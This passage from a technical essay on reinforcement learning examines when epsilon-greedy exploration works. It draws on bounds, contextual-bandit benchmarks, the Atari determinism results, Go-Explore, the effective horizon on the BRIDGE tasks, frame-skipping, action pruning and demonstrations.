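| Rewards | 1/α² |
|---|---|
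| Goal only | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| Breadcrumbs every two steps towards the goal | at most 1.1 million |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal, once the agent collects them all | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

(The formula for the breadcrumbs leaves out accidental exploration on steps the agent already gets right. Including it would less than triple the 1.1 million.)

The third grid shows that dense rewards, which practitioners often say make a task easy for epsilon-greedy, also have to point the right way. Suppose every correct press in the twenty-step lock earns a reward of 1/20, for the same total of 1. The first correct press in each state then makes that button the greedy action. A Q-learning agent with zero initial estimates and ε = 0.1 opens this lock after fewer than 70 episodes on average, compared with about a million when only the last press is rewarded. α depends on rewards only through each policy's total,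 so potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing those totals, leaves α unchanged.

The spacing of rewards also affects how fast regret grows. With the best choice of ε, regret over T episodes grows as T^(B/(B+1)) in the helpful grid, which is √T for B = 1 and T^(2/3) for B = 2. For an arbitrary task, Dann and colleagues can guarantee only T^((H+1)/(H+2)). At that rate, with H = 20, halving the average regret per episode would take about four million times as many episodes.

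### When actions don't affect what comes next

Dann and colleagues also consider tasks where all actions lead to similar next states. If switching actions changes the probability of any next state by at most a factor of δ, then α is at least √(ε/(Aδ^H)) times the policy's shortfall. For H = 20, raising δ from 1 to 1.05 lowers this guarantee by a factor of 1.6, and raising it to 2 lowers the guarantee by a factor of about a thousand.

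When δ = 1, the action does not affect the next state, so the task is a contextual bandit and the horizon disappears from the exponent. In each round the agent sees a context (such as a user's viewing history), chooses an action (such as a film to recommend), and observes the reward for that action only. The recommendation does not affect which user arrives next. The regret of epsilon-greedy grows as T^(2/3), as in the ordinary bandit.

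Random exploration is therefore sufficient here, but experiments suggest that it's often unnecessary. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, compared contextual bandit algorithms on more than 500 classification datasets. They treated each possible label as an action and showed the algorithm only whether its chosen label was right. One of the methods was plain greedy (ε = 0). The others were:

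- RegCB, an optimistic method that judges each action by the best outcome that any well-fitting model predicts for it
- Cover-NU, which trains several policies to disagree with one another and chooses among their actions
- greedy bagging, an approximation of Thompson sampling that trains several policies on random resamples of the data
- epsilon-greedy

Each entry in the table is the number of datasets where the method did significantly better than plain greedy minus the number where it did significantly worse. The results depend on whether the losses for right and wrong answers are coded as −1 and 0 or as 0 and 1. The first two columns use fixed settings on 330 held-out datasets, and the last two use the best settings for each of 530 datasets.

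| Method | Fixed, −1/0 | Fixed, 0/1 | Tuned, −1/0 | Tuned, 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | +7 | +64 | +30 | +124 |
| Cover-NU | −10 | +17 | +93 | +150 |
| Greedy bagging | −50 | −36 | +22 | +75 |
| Epsilon-greedy | −54 | −52 | −58 | −5 |

With fixed settings and the −1/0 coding, which worked better on most of the datasets, the greedy algorithm came a close second to RegCB. It came third with the other coding and fourth when the researchers tuned each method, possibly because it has fewer settings to tune. Epsilon-greedy came last in all four comparisons. Its random actions reduced its reward and provided little information that the greedy algorithm did not get anyway.

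Bietti and colleagues suggest that a greedy agent explores because contexts vary. An action that looks bad for one user looks good for another, so the agent ends up trying it. Greedy did best on datasets where an ordinary classifier makes few errors, and it struggled on small datasets. It also failed badly on some datasets where Cover-NU did well. Because greedy never randomises, a company that uses it also gets logs that are little use for evaluating other policies later.

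Even a greedy agent may act partly at random. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) studies greedy agents that predict rewards with boosted decision trees, a model built in small steps. To avoid overfitting, training stops when another step no longer improves predictions on a randomly chosen part of the data. If the evidence for a difference between two actions is weak, the random choice of data determines whether the model learns that difference, so the greedy action varies from one training run to the next. The paper shows that, with two actions and no context, this is equivalent to Thompson sampling. In simulations based on business data, the greedy method performed well against epsilon-greedy and a theoretically optimal method.

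### When a greedy agent gets stuck

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when plain greedy succeeds, assuming the agent knows a finite set of possible reward functions that includes the true one. Greedy can fail if this set contains a decoy. In a bandit, a decoy is a false reward function that ranks a bad action as best but correctly predicts that action's average reward. An agent that believes the decoy keeps taking the bad action, because the rewards it receives fit that belief.

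The two-action bandit introduced at the start has a decoy. The first action always gives 1/2, and the second gives 3/4 on average. An agent that estimates that the second averages only 1/4 takes the first forever and gets the 1/2 it expects. There would be no decoy if the agent knew that the two averages add up to 5/4, because a reward of 1/2 from the first action would then imply that the second averages 3/4.

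Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy's regret grows only logarithmically if there is no decoy. If there is one, greedy has a positive probability of getting stuck on it forever, at least when it starts with one sample of each action, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. These results describe the long run. The probability of getting stuck can be very small, and the constant in the logarithmic bound can be very large.

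They also show that when greedy succeeds, the choice of algorithm matters little. Without decoys, any algorithm succeeds as long as it stops taking an action once it has established the action's reward and that the action is suboptimal.

In a contextual bandit, a decoy has to predict the right reward in every context, which is harder. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, and the agent has to learn the weights. If each action's features vary between contexts, even slightly, the agent can work out all the weights from whatever actions it takes, so decoys can't exist. But suppose one action has a feature no other action shares. If the agent underestimates the weight on that feature, it may never take the action and so never correct the mistake.

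Decoys also exist in almost every problem where the agent knows only that similar actions in similar contexts have similar rewards. In these problems, trying one action gives no precise information about dissimilar ones. The greedy algorithm therefore seems to need both varied contexts and a model that uses the rewards of one action to predict those of others.

The same theory covers episodic reinforcement learning. In the lock with costs, a decoy is a world where opening the lock gives no reward. The best policy in that world is to quit at the first press, and its return is exactly 0 both there and in the true world. A greedy agent whose estimates match the decoy therefore never gets evidence against it. An epsilon-greedy agent eventually does, but only after an exponentially long time.

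### Linear-quadratic control

In linear-quadratic control, adding simple random noise to the actions is also an optimal way to explore. The next state in this setting is a weighted sum of the current state and action plus a random disturbance, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. One example is holding a drone at a fixed height, where the cost combines the squared distance from the target with the squared correction to the motor's thrust. Dann and colleagues cite the proof, which is in Simchowitz and Foster's *Naive exploration is optimal for online LQR* (2020). It is specific to linear-quadratic control and doesn't extend to MDPs in general.

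The same equations apply in every state, so a small push in any state gives information about all the equations, and the agent has no distant state to find. Small estimation errors also add little regret near the optimum, as a rough calculation with one unknown number shows. If the noise has variance σ², the agent's estimates after T steps have a squared error of about 1/(σ²T). The regret per step from this error is proportional to its square, so over T steps it adds up to about 1/σ². The noise adds about σ²T. The two balance when σ² is 1/√T, which gives a total regret of about √T. For epsilon-greedy on a bandit, the loss was proportional to the error, not its square, and the same balancing gave T^(2/3).

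### How well do these measures predict practice?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested covering length on 155 deterministic tasks, most of them shortened versions of Atari and other video games. They calculated it exactly for each task and used it to predict how many training steps PPO and DQN, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms that explore randomly, would need to find the best policy. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 6.3 million for PPO and 3.9 million for DQN. The predictions also ranked tasks poorly by difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

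Random exploration often works partly because an agent rarely needs to visit every state-action pair. The lock that rewards each correct press has the same covering length as the original lock, 2.8 million steps, but an epsilon-greedy agent can open it within 70 episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different measure, the effective horizon, that takes rewards into account.

The myopic exploration gap takes them into account too, but Laidlaw and colleagues call the bounds based on it impractical and often vacuous, meaning too large to be useful. Even for the helpful breadcrumb grid, H²d/α² is about 36 billion episodes on a 7 × 7 board with B = 2 and ε = 0.1. A direct estimate is far lower, at roughly 27,000 episodes. Even if the greedy actions all move the agent the wrong way, exploratory draws reach the next breadcrumb about once in 3,800 episodes, and the agent should need to find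 only six breadcrumbs and the goal.

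## How much does epsilon-greedy owe to nearly deterministic environments?

In a deterministic task, the same actions from the same start always lead to the same place. An epsilon-greedy agent that finds a reward by chance can return to it by repeating its actions, and its later random actions only need to extend that path. Many of the games that made epsilon-greedy popular are almost fully deterministic, so some of its success may not carry over to random environments.

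### Returning to the frontier

Suppose an agent has found a reward h steps from the start, and its greedy actions now follow the same path. The probability that it reaches the reward again without drawing a random action is (1 − ε)^h. For h = 100, this is 37% at ε = 0.01 but 0.003% at ε = 0.1.

The agent also has to explore once it arrives. The chance of returning in h greedy steps and then making an exploratory draw is ε(1 − ε)^h, which is highest at ε = 1/(h + 1). For h = 100, the best ε is about 0.01, and the agent explores at the frontier about once in 270 episodes. At ε = 0.1 it does so about once in 380,000. These figures assume that the agent loses the path after any deviation. In a corridor where a wrong action only sets the agent back one step, a much higher ε does little harm.

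Replay works only if the greedy actions lead to the frontier. They do in the lock that rewards every correct press, but not in the original lock, where partial progress brings no reward.

Random transitions make replaying a path harder because the same actions may lead to different states. The agent therefore also needs to know what to do in the states around that path.

### The Brute and sticky actions

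The original Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for testing agents on Atari 2600 games, started a game in the same state every time, and in almost every game the player's actions determined everything that followed. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how far an agent could get by exploiting this determinism.

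The Brute agent stores every sequence of actions and screens it has seen in a tree. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In effect, it is an epsilon-greedy agent with a perfect memory and no ability to generalise. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to make memorised sequences unreliable. At each frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames.

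| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's performance collapsed, while DQN, which explores with epsilon-greedy, lost 11% on Asterix and almost nothing elsewhere. Epsilon-greedy probably explains part of this difference. Machado and colleagues point out that another way to add randomness to a game, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, matches what epsilon-greedy does. A DQN agent therefore learns under noise even when the game has none, and can't depend on one exact sequence of actions.

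Sticky actions are also a mild disturbance in Atari. The delay averages a third of a frame, and agents usually hold each chosen action for about four frames. If they hold it for four, the old action persists through all of them only 0.4% of the time. The same rule would be severe in the twenty-step lock. If the correct button changes ten times in the sequence, each change would fail a quarter of the time, so an agent that knows the combination would open the lock in only 5.6% of attempts.

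The results rule out the simplest suspicion, that DQN's scores come from memorising a sequence of actions as the Brute does. But five games are a small sample, and DQN would also show no drop in a game where it never finds a reward.

Earlier attempts to add randomness were weaker. In the original DQN tests, each game began with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30. The rest of the game was deterministic, and methods like the Brute still did well. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the delay made no difference. Laidlaw and colleagues note that tests of DQN and two well-known successors, Rainbow and MuZero, all used games that were deterministic after one of 30 starting states. Two other popular collections of tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite and MiniGrid, are also deterministic once an episode has begun.

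### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that explicitly uses determinism. They argued that exploration often fails because of what they call derailment, in which the random actions meant to discover something new divert the agent before it reaches unexplored states. Go-Explore avoids this by first returning to a promising state without exploring, and only then acting at random.

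It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens by shrinking each one to 11 × 8 pixels with eight shades of grey. Each round, it picks an entry, favouring those that look promising, and restores the game to that exact state. It then takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time, and adds any new situations to the archive.

An archive of visited states greatly reduces the million attempts otherwise needed to open the twenty-step lock. If the algorithm always restores the farthest state and presses buttons at random from there, it fails 20 times on average before it opens the lock. If it instead picks a state uniformly at random from the archive, it needs about 107 attempts. The archive preserves progress that has earned no reward, which an epsilon-greedy agent's value estimates can't do.

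In Montezuma's Revenge, this first phase used no neural network and no knowledge of the game, yet it completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs of 1.2 billion frames. DQN and similar methods had scored 2,500 points or less and never completed that level, even with up to 22 billion frames.

This phase produces a fixed list of actions, which would fail under sticky actions just as the Brute did. In a second phase, Go-Explore therefore trains a neural network in a randomised version of the game. The network starts near the end of a successful run, close to the reward, and the starting point moves back once the network does as well from there as the original run did. This worked in 40% of attempts with a single run to learn from, and in every attempt with ten. The final networks averaged 43,763 points in a test with sticky actions and random starts, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier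 method.

Most of the rival algorithms had to cope with randomness throughout training, so the comparison is uneven. Ecoffet and colleagues defend it by arguing that engineers usually train robots in simulators first, and that a simulator may as well be deterministic if only the final behaviour has to be robust. They accept that this doesn't help when an agent must learn in the real world, or when no action reliably leads back to a state. In poker, for example, a player can't choose to be dealt two aces.

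*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of Go-Explore without resets, which trains a network to return to archived states in games that stay random throughout. All the scores below come from tests with sticky actions, and both versions of Go-Explore used hand-coded information such as the room number.

| Game | Best earlier method | Go-Explore with resets | Go-Explore without resets |
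|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 1,731,645 | 97,728 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 102,571 | 20,093 |

The version without resets scored far lower but was still improving when training ended, and it easily beat the earlier methods, which lacked its hand-coded information. Determinism made it easy to return to earlier situations, but it was not essential. After a return, letting the network choose the exploratory actions eventually uncovered more than four times as many new situations as random actions did.

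An experiment with a simulated robot arm gave more direct evidence of derailment. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. Go-Explore solved the task with resets and random actions. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited situations, using the same grouping of states, found no reward even with 50 times as much training. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment.

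### The effective horizon

Go-Explore and the Brute succeed by replaying exact sequences. Laidlaw and colleagues asked why ordinary deep reinforcement learning also does so well in deterministic tasks. Their answer starts from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which builds a plan one action at a time:

1. From the current point in the plan, try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
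2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
3. Take the sequence with the highest average and add its first action to the plan.
4. Start again from the beginning, replay the plan, and choose the next action in the same way.

GORP repeats this for each of the H steps. There are A^k sequences at each step, each needs m episodes, and an episode takes H steps, so the total cost is

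$$H\cdot A^k\cdot m\cdot H = H^2A^{\,k+\log_A m}.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min_k\left(k+\log_A m_k\right),$$

where m_k is the number of random episodes per sequence that GORP needs to find the best policy with probability at least 1/2. The cost is then H²·A^(H_eff), compared with about H·A^H in the worst case. When random play barely distinguishes the best action from the next best, m_k is large.

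The twenty-step lock shows how much the rewards matter:

| Version of the lock | Effective horizon |
|---|---|
| Reward only for opening it | about 19 |
| Reward only for opening it, and a small cost for each correct press | about 20 |
| Reward of 1/20 for each correct press | 1 |
| The same rewards, paid together at the end of the attempt | 1 |

When every correct press earns a reward, GORP needs only one random episode per button to identify the correct press, because a correct press leads to a total of at least 1/20 and a wrong one to 0. It therefore needs at most 20² × 2 = 800 steps. Delaying the same rewards changes nothing, because GORP compares the totals of whole episodes. When only opening the lock earns a reward, the correct first press still has a higher value under random play, but only by about 1/500,000.

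In the lock that penalizes presses, even the exact values of random play wrongly favor quitting, because a random player usually takes the penalty for a press or two and then fails. GORP has to look at least 14 presses ahead before continuing has a higher average return than quitting.

Freeway falls between these extremes. Laidlaw and colleagues analysed its first 50 decisions, made at two per second with three actions to choose from. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. They show that the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which reduces the bound to about 180 million steps. A tighter calculation gives a horizon of 8.1 and a bound of about 18 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps. Random play is informative here because the further the chicken is across the road, the more likely it is to reach the other side, even if it moves at random.

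The effective horizon can be small even when the myopic exploration gap gives a bound too large to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a task with two routes, one worth H and the other H − 1, where the immediate rewards are enough to find the better one, so the effective horizon is 1. But an epsilon-greedy agent that had settled on the worse route would face the same problem as in the distracting grid, so the bound of Dann and colleagues grows as A^H. GORP always compares the alternatives before it settles on a route, while an epsilon-greedy agent is not guaranteed to. The effective horizon is therefore a better guide to typical behaviour than to the worst case.

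### BRIDGE: 155 deterministic tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks on which they also tested covering length. BRIDGE lists every state and transition of each task. It contains 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels from the generated video games in Procgen, and 33 MiniGrid mazes. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, and the largest tasks have tens of millions of states.

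In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest Q-value under purely random play would be optimal. These were mostly the tasks that PPO could solve within five million steps.

| Is it optimal to be greedy on random play's Q-values? | PPO solved | PPO did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of the others. DQN solved 117 tasks in all. GORP found the best policy in fewer steps than DQN on more than half of the BRIDGE tasks, although it learns only a list of actions.

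The effective-horizon bound also ranked the tasks by difficulty better than other bounds. The table compares each bound with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed on the tasks they solved. The planning-window bound is also based on looking a limited number of steps ahead, but it leaves out all later rewards instead of estimating them with random play.

| Bound | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
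|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon, H²·A^(H_eff) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31-fold | 67-fold |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000-fold | 80,000-fold |
| Optimistic exploration (R-MAX), SAH | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20-fold | 31-fold |

PPO's results had a correlation of 0.77 with DQN's, so the effective horizon's correlation of 0.81 is about as good as one could hope for. The effective horizon also predicted how reward shaping and pre-trained policies changed a task's difficulty.

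PPO and DQN don't explore optimistically, so there is little reason to expect an R-MAX bound to predict which tasks they find hard. The low correlation for optimistic exploration therefore doesn't mean that an optimistic agent would do badly. On the Freeway task, which has 34,000 states, R-MAX would need at most 5.1 million steps, fewer than the effective horizon bound for GORP. The advantage of random exploration is that the number of steps it needs doesn't have to grow with the number of states. An Atari console has 1,024 bits of memory, so a full game could have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states.

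The effective horizon overestimates training time when an agent can reuse what it has learned. In a version of Pong with 30 decisions, it predicts about five billion steps. GORP needed more than 80 million, and PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000, probably because once they had learned to hit the ball they could use that skill in every rally, while GORP has to work out each step separately.

### Why random play can be a good guide

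*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2025 paper on training language models to solve maths problems, identifies a class of tasks in which it is always optimal to choose the action with the highest Q-value under a random policy. The result holds when transitions are deterministic, each state can be reached by only one path, and the only reward is a fixed amount for success at the end.

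If success is still possible after an action, random play has some chance of achieving it, so the action's Q-value is above zero. Otherwise the value is zero. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest value therefore never enters a dead end while success is still possible, and in a deterministic task it is certain to succeed. In a small test of this kind, the method found the same best sequence as Q-learning with epsilon-greedy.

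The argument fails if outcomes are random. Suppose one door leads to a room with two buttons, one that always wins and one that always loses, and another door leads to a lottery that wins 60% of the time. Under random play the first door wins only 50% of the time, so the lottery looks better, even though an agent that learned which button to press would always win behind the first door. A deterministic task could not contain such a lottery.

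The theorem assumes exact Q-values and does not cover how much experience an agent needs to estimate them. The original lock meets all the theorem's conditions, and an agent acting greedily on the true Q-values would open it at once. But the value of the first correct press is only about one in half a million, so an agent needs roughly half a million episodes to measure it.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of the BRIDGE results. It studies policies that choose actions based on how well things usually turn out afterward, without accounting for the better choices the policy itself will make later. It suggests that deep reinforcement learning behaves approximately like this, which would explain why the algorithms perform poorly when random play is misleading. In 140 randomly chosen MDPs with 4 to 122 states, these policies tended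 to be less self-consistent on tasks with a larger estimated effective horizon. This supports the explanation, but such small tasks can't show that large neural networks work the same way.

### The same tasks with sticky actions

GORP needs determinism because it replays its plan to reach the same state again and again. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces this replay with generalisation. Like GORP, its algorithm, shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning (SQIRL), learns what to do one step at a time and acts at random after the steps it has learned. But SQIRL trains a neural network to predict the total reward from each state and action, so it can estimate values in states it has never seen. To look k steps ahead, it applies k − 1 rounds of value iteration to these predictions.

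For random tasks, the researchers define the effective horizon as the smallest value of

$$k+\log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2},$$

where Δ_k is the smallest difference between the best and next-best actions after k − 1 rounds of value iteration on random play's Q-values. They consider only those k for which the greedy policy is optimal. SQIRL's cost is exponential in this number instead of H, provided that the network predicts well on data like its training data.

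With sticky actions added to all 155 BRIDGE tasks, acting greedily on the Q-values of random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of them, so random play is often still a good guide when the environment isn't deterministic. The table shows how many tasks each algorithm solved within five million steps.

| Algorithm | Deterministic | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
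| PPO | 95 | 96 |
| DQN | 117 | 76 |
| SQIRL | not tested | 69 |
| GORP | no total given | 26 |

SQIRL shows that random exploration can work in random environments if the agent generalises. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. It had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers searched for the best k and m for each task but tried only two settings each for PPO and DQN. They present SQIRL as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical replacement.

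DQN's drop from 117 to 76 is the most direct sign that epsilon-greedy benefits from determinism, but the two experiments differed in several other ways.

The definition of success changed. In the deterministic tasks, an agent needed only one evaluation episode with the best possible reward. With sticky actions, its average over 100 episodes had to reach the exact optimum, which requires good decisions in many more states than those on a single path. DQN failed by this standard even though it reached 98% of the optimum on one version of Atlantis and 97% on one version of Q\*bert. Chance also affected the results, since a perfect policy can average just below the optimum over 100 episodes and a slightly worse one can reach it.

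DQN's settings also differed between the two experiments. DQN calculates its updates with an older copy of its network, which it replaced every 1,000 steps in the first experiment and every 8,000 in the second. Some of DQN's failures look like training problems. In a simple maze with sticky actions, GORP found an optimal plan within 10,000 steps, so random play must reach the reward easily, yet DQN scored zero. In three other tasks, GORP succeeded within 120,000 steps, while DQN failed after five million.

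PPO also explores by random choice, drawing each action from its current policy, yet it solved one more task with sticky actions than without. This makes it less likely that the loss of determinism explains all of DQN's drop. Something about DQN, its settings or the stricter test must account for at least part of the difference. Separating these causes would require an experiment that changed only the environment's randomness.

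Sticky actions were also much more disruptive in BRIDGE than in ordinary Atari tests, because a decision in most of its Atari games lasts 30 frames, or half a second, and the repeated action replaces the whole decision. Machado and colleagues found that DQN's performance dropped very little in full-length games with ordinary sticky actions. Determinism therefore seems to help DQN most when it needs a near-perfect sequence of coarse decisions, and much less when it can correct small errors as it goes.

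### When randomness helps

Randomness in the environment can also help the agent explore. In the earlier four-state example, an agent with ε = 0.1 tries the untried action, going on in the last state, only about once in 160,000 episodes. If stopping fails 10% of the time in the first three states and the agent moves on instead, that rises to about once in 6,600 episodes. The agent reaches the last state more often, although it still has to choose the untried action when it gets there.

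*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found a similar effect in tasks that never end. In some of them, agents got stuck in low-reward states and explored too little to escape. When the environment reset the agent with probability 0.001 at each step, the agent no longer had to escape on its own, and the learned policies were significantly better overall across the tasks.

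In Swimmer, where the agent controls a simulated swimming robot, the paper's explanation is almost the opposite. Without resets, the agent visited a wider range of states but never settled on a good policy. Resets helped by keeping it in a smaller region.

A reset can rescue an agent that is stuck, whereas in the twenty-step lock it undoes the agent's progress.

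## How do features, prior knowledge and generalisation make up for weak exploration?

Before training starts, a designer decides how often the agent acts, which actions it can choose and where each episode begins, and may add demonstrations or extra rewards. Several of these choices shorten the run of lucky actions that epsilon-greedy needs. Other choices, along with generalisation between similar states, let the agent learn more from each visit.

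### Holding each action longer

Atari agents usually hold each action for four frames. This practice, called frame-skipping, began as a way to save computation, but it also makes rewards easier to reach by chance. Suppose the correct button in the twenty-step lock changes after every fourth press. An agent that repeats each choice four times makes five decisions instead of twenty, so random play opens the lock once in 32 episodes instead of once in a million. If quitting is the greedy action everywhere and ε is 0.1, the chance of opening the lock rises from one in 10²⁶ to one in 3.2 million. But an agent that repeats each choice five times can never open this lock.

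In the version of Montezuma's Revenge in Laidlaw and colleagues' BRIDGE collection, an agent can earn a reward within 15 decisions, each lasting 24 frames. An agent that acted on every frame would make 360 decisions in the same time.

Dabney and colleagues' method repeats only the exploratory actions. Frame-skipping repeats the greedy ones too, so it also limits what the agent can do once it has learned the task. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this cost with the price of inertia,

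$$\Delta=\max_{s,a}\left[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,aa)\right].$$

Here Q\*(s,a) is the value of taking action a once and then acting optimally, and Q\*(s,aa) is the value of taking it twice and then acting optimally. Δ is 0 in a lock with the same correct button throughout, but 1 if the correct button ever changes, because pressing the old button again after the change ends the attempt.

They prove that holding every action for d steps lowers the best achievable value by at most

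$$\Delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d-1}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{d})},$$

which is about 75Δ for γ = 0.99 and d = 4. In return, errors in the Q-values do less damage. If every estimate may be off by e, acting greedily on them can cost up to 198e when the agent decides at every step, but only 49e when it decides at every fourth. Frame-skipping can therefore help even if it does nothing for exploration.

Their experiments varied d under epsilon-greedy exploration. In one, a Q-learning agent with ε = 0.05 moved through a grid world with pits, and randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring cells shared their Q-values. The best achievable score fell steadily as d rose, but after 6,000 episodes the agents that had learned the most held each action for more than one step (d > 1).

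The other two used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. In Acrobot, an agent swings a two-link arm above a given height as fast as it can. After 8,000 episodes, d = 3 worked best, even though the researchers had tuned the other settings for d = 1. Lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.99 without frame-skipping also cut the average time, by 11.8 steps to 95.6. That change shortens the horizon without making exploratory actions last longer, so part of the benefit of frame-skipping probably comes from the shorter horizon. Setting d = 5 with no discounting did better still, which could be due to better exploration or to discounting changing the agent's objective.

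The largest effect was in simulated soccer, where the agent learned to defend against two attackers. A defender makes about 100 decisions per episode, and the only reward comes at the end. With ε = 0.01 and d = 1, the agent was only slightly better than random after 50,000 episodes. With d = 32, which leaves about three decisions per episode, it outperformed a defender from the team that won the RoboCup competition in 2010 and 2012. Random play kept the attackers from scoring in 10% of episodes at d = 1 and in 15% at d = 128. Since random play already succeeded fairly often, most of the improvement must have come from learning more from each success.

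The best d depends on the task. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) cites an earlier finding that an agent played Seaquest best when it acted only once every 180 frames, or three seconds. In *Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (2021), repeating actions helped on every task in the comparison except Pendulum. The paper gives another reason for this besides exploration, which is that longer actions have larger effects, so their values are easier to tell apart. Its game-playing agents explored by adding noise to the network's weights, so those results don't directly concern epsilon-greedy.

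### Removing useless actions

Random play takes 10²⁰ episodes on average to open a lock with ten buttons. If a designer knows that eight of the buttons are never correct and removes them, the average falls to about a million.

The share of actions that make progress matters more than the total number of actions. In a corridor with one action that moves forward and two that move back, like Kakade's chain, random play takes about 6.3 million steps on average to reach a goal twenty steps away. If the designer removes one of the backward actions, the average falls to 420. Dabney and colleagues list this kind of drift away from the goal among the weaknesses of their own method, which also chooses uniformly among the actions.

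Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that removing actions can be crucial for learning in video games, and noted that designers mostly choose which ones to remove by intuition. An agent can also learn which actions to exclude. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, gave DQN a second network that predicts which actions are invalid, trained on a signal from the environment. The agent learned considerably faster than ordinary DQN in text-based games with over a thousand actions. If only 20 of 1,000 commands are valid in each situation, excluding the invalid ones raises the chance of guessing two particular valid commands in a row from one in a million to one in 400.

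### Starting closer to the reward

The designer can also shorten the sequence of lucky actions the agent needs by starting some episodes partway through the task. If each attempt at the lock without costs starts in one of its twenty states, chosen at random, an agent that acts randomly opens it in about 5% of attempts.

Working backwards from the end, as in Go-Explore's second phase, is also efficient. An agent that starts one press from the end finds the correct button in two attempts on average. The designer then moves the start back by one press. The agent doesn't have to finish the lock again to learn the new press, because a correct press now leads to a state with a positive estimate. Each new press takes two more attempts on average, for a total of about 40.

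The starting states can come from a demonstration. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) gives the example of a simulated figure learning a backflip. If every episode starts from a standing pose, the figure has to learn the take-off before it can practise anything later. Starting from random moments in a recorded backflip lets it practise the landing from the start of training. According to *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), Salimans and Chen used states from a single demonstration to train a standard agent to a high score in Montezuma's Revenge. The paper's own method restarts the agent from states in its best episodes so far, so it needs no demonstration.

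*A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises a theoretical result by Kakade and Langford that explains why this works. The possible shortfall of a policy grows with the largest value of

$$\frac{\rho^*(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where ρ\*(s) is the share of time the best policy spends in state s, and μ(s) is the probability of starting there. This is another coverage ratio. In the lock, it is 1 if the agent starts in each of the twenty states equally often, and infinite if it always starts at the first.

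Choosing the start states requires a simulator or some other way to put the agent in them. A robot, for example, can't begin an episode halfway through a backflip. *Curious Explorer* (2021) objects that theorists often assume an agent can start in any state, although the task determines where episodes start.

### Demonstrations and pre-trained policies

A demonstration can also supply the agent's first policy. Suppose an agent has learned from recordings to press the correct button with probability 0.8 in every state of the lock. It opens the lock once in 87 episodes on average. If the probability is only 0.01 in one of the states, the success rate falls to once in about 6,900 episodes, and if that probability is zero, the agent never succeeds by following the policy.

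Epsilon-greedy makes poor use of such a policy because it uses only the most likely action and ignores the probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the correct button a probability of 0.8 in fifteen states and 0.4 in the other five. An agent that draws its actions from these probabilities opens the lock once in about 2,800 episodes. If it instead treats the more likely button as the greedy action, with ε = 0.1, it has to find the correct button by exploration in all five of those other states. It then opens the lock once in 6.9 million episodes, which is less often than if it pressed buttons at random.

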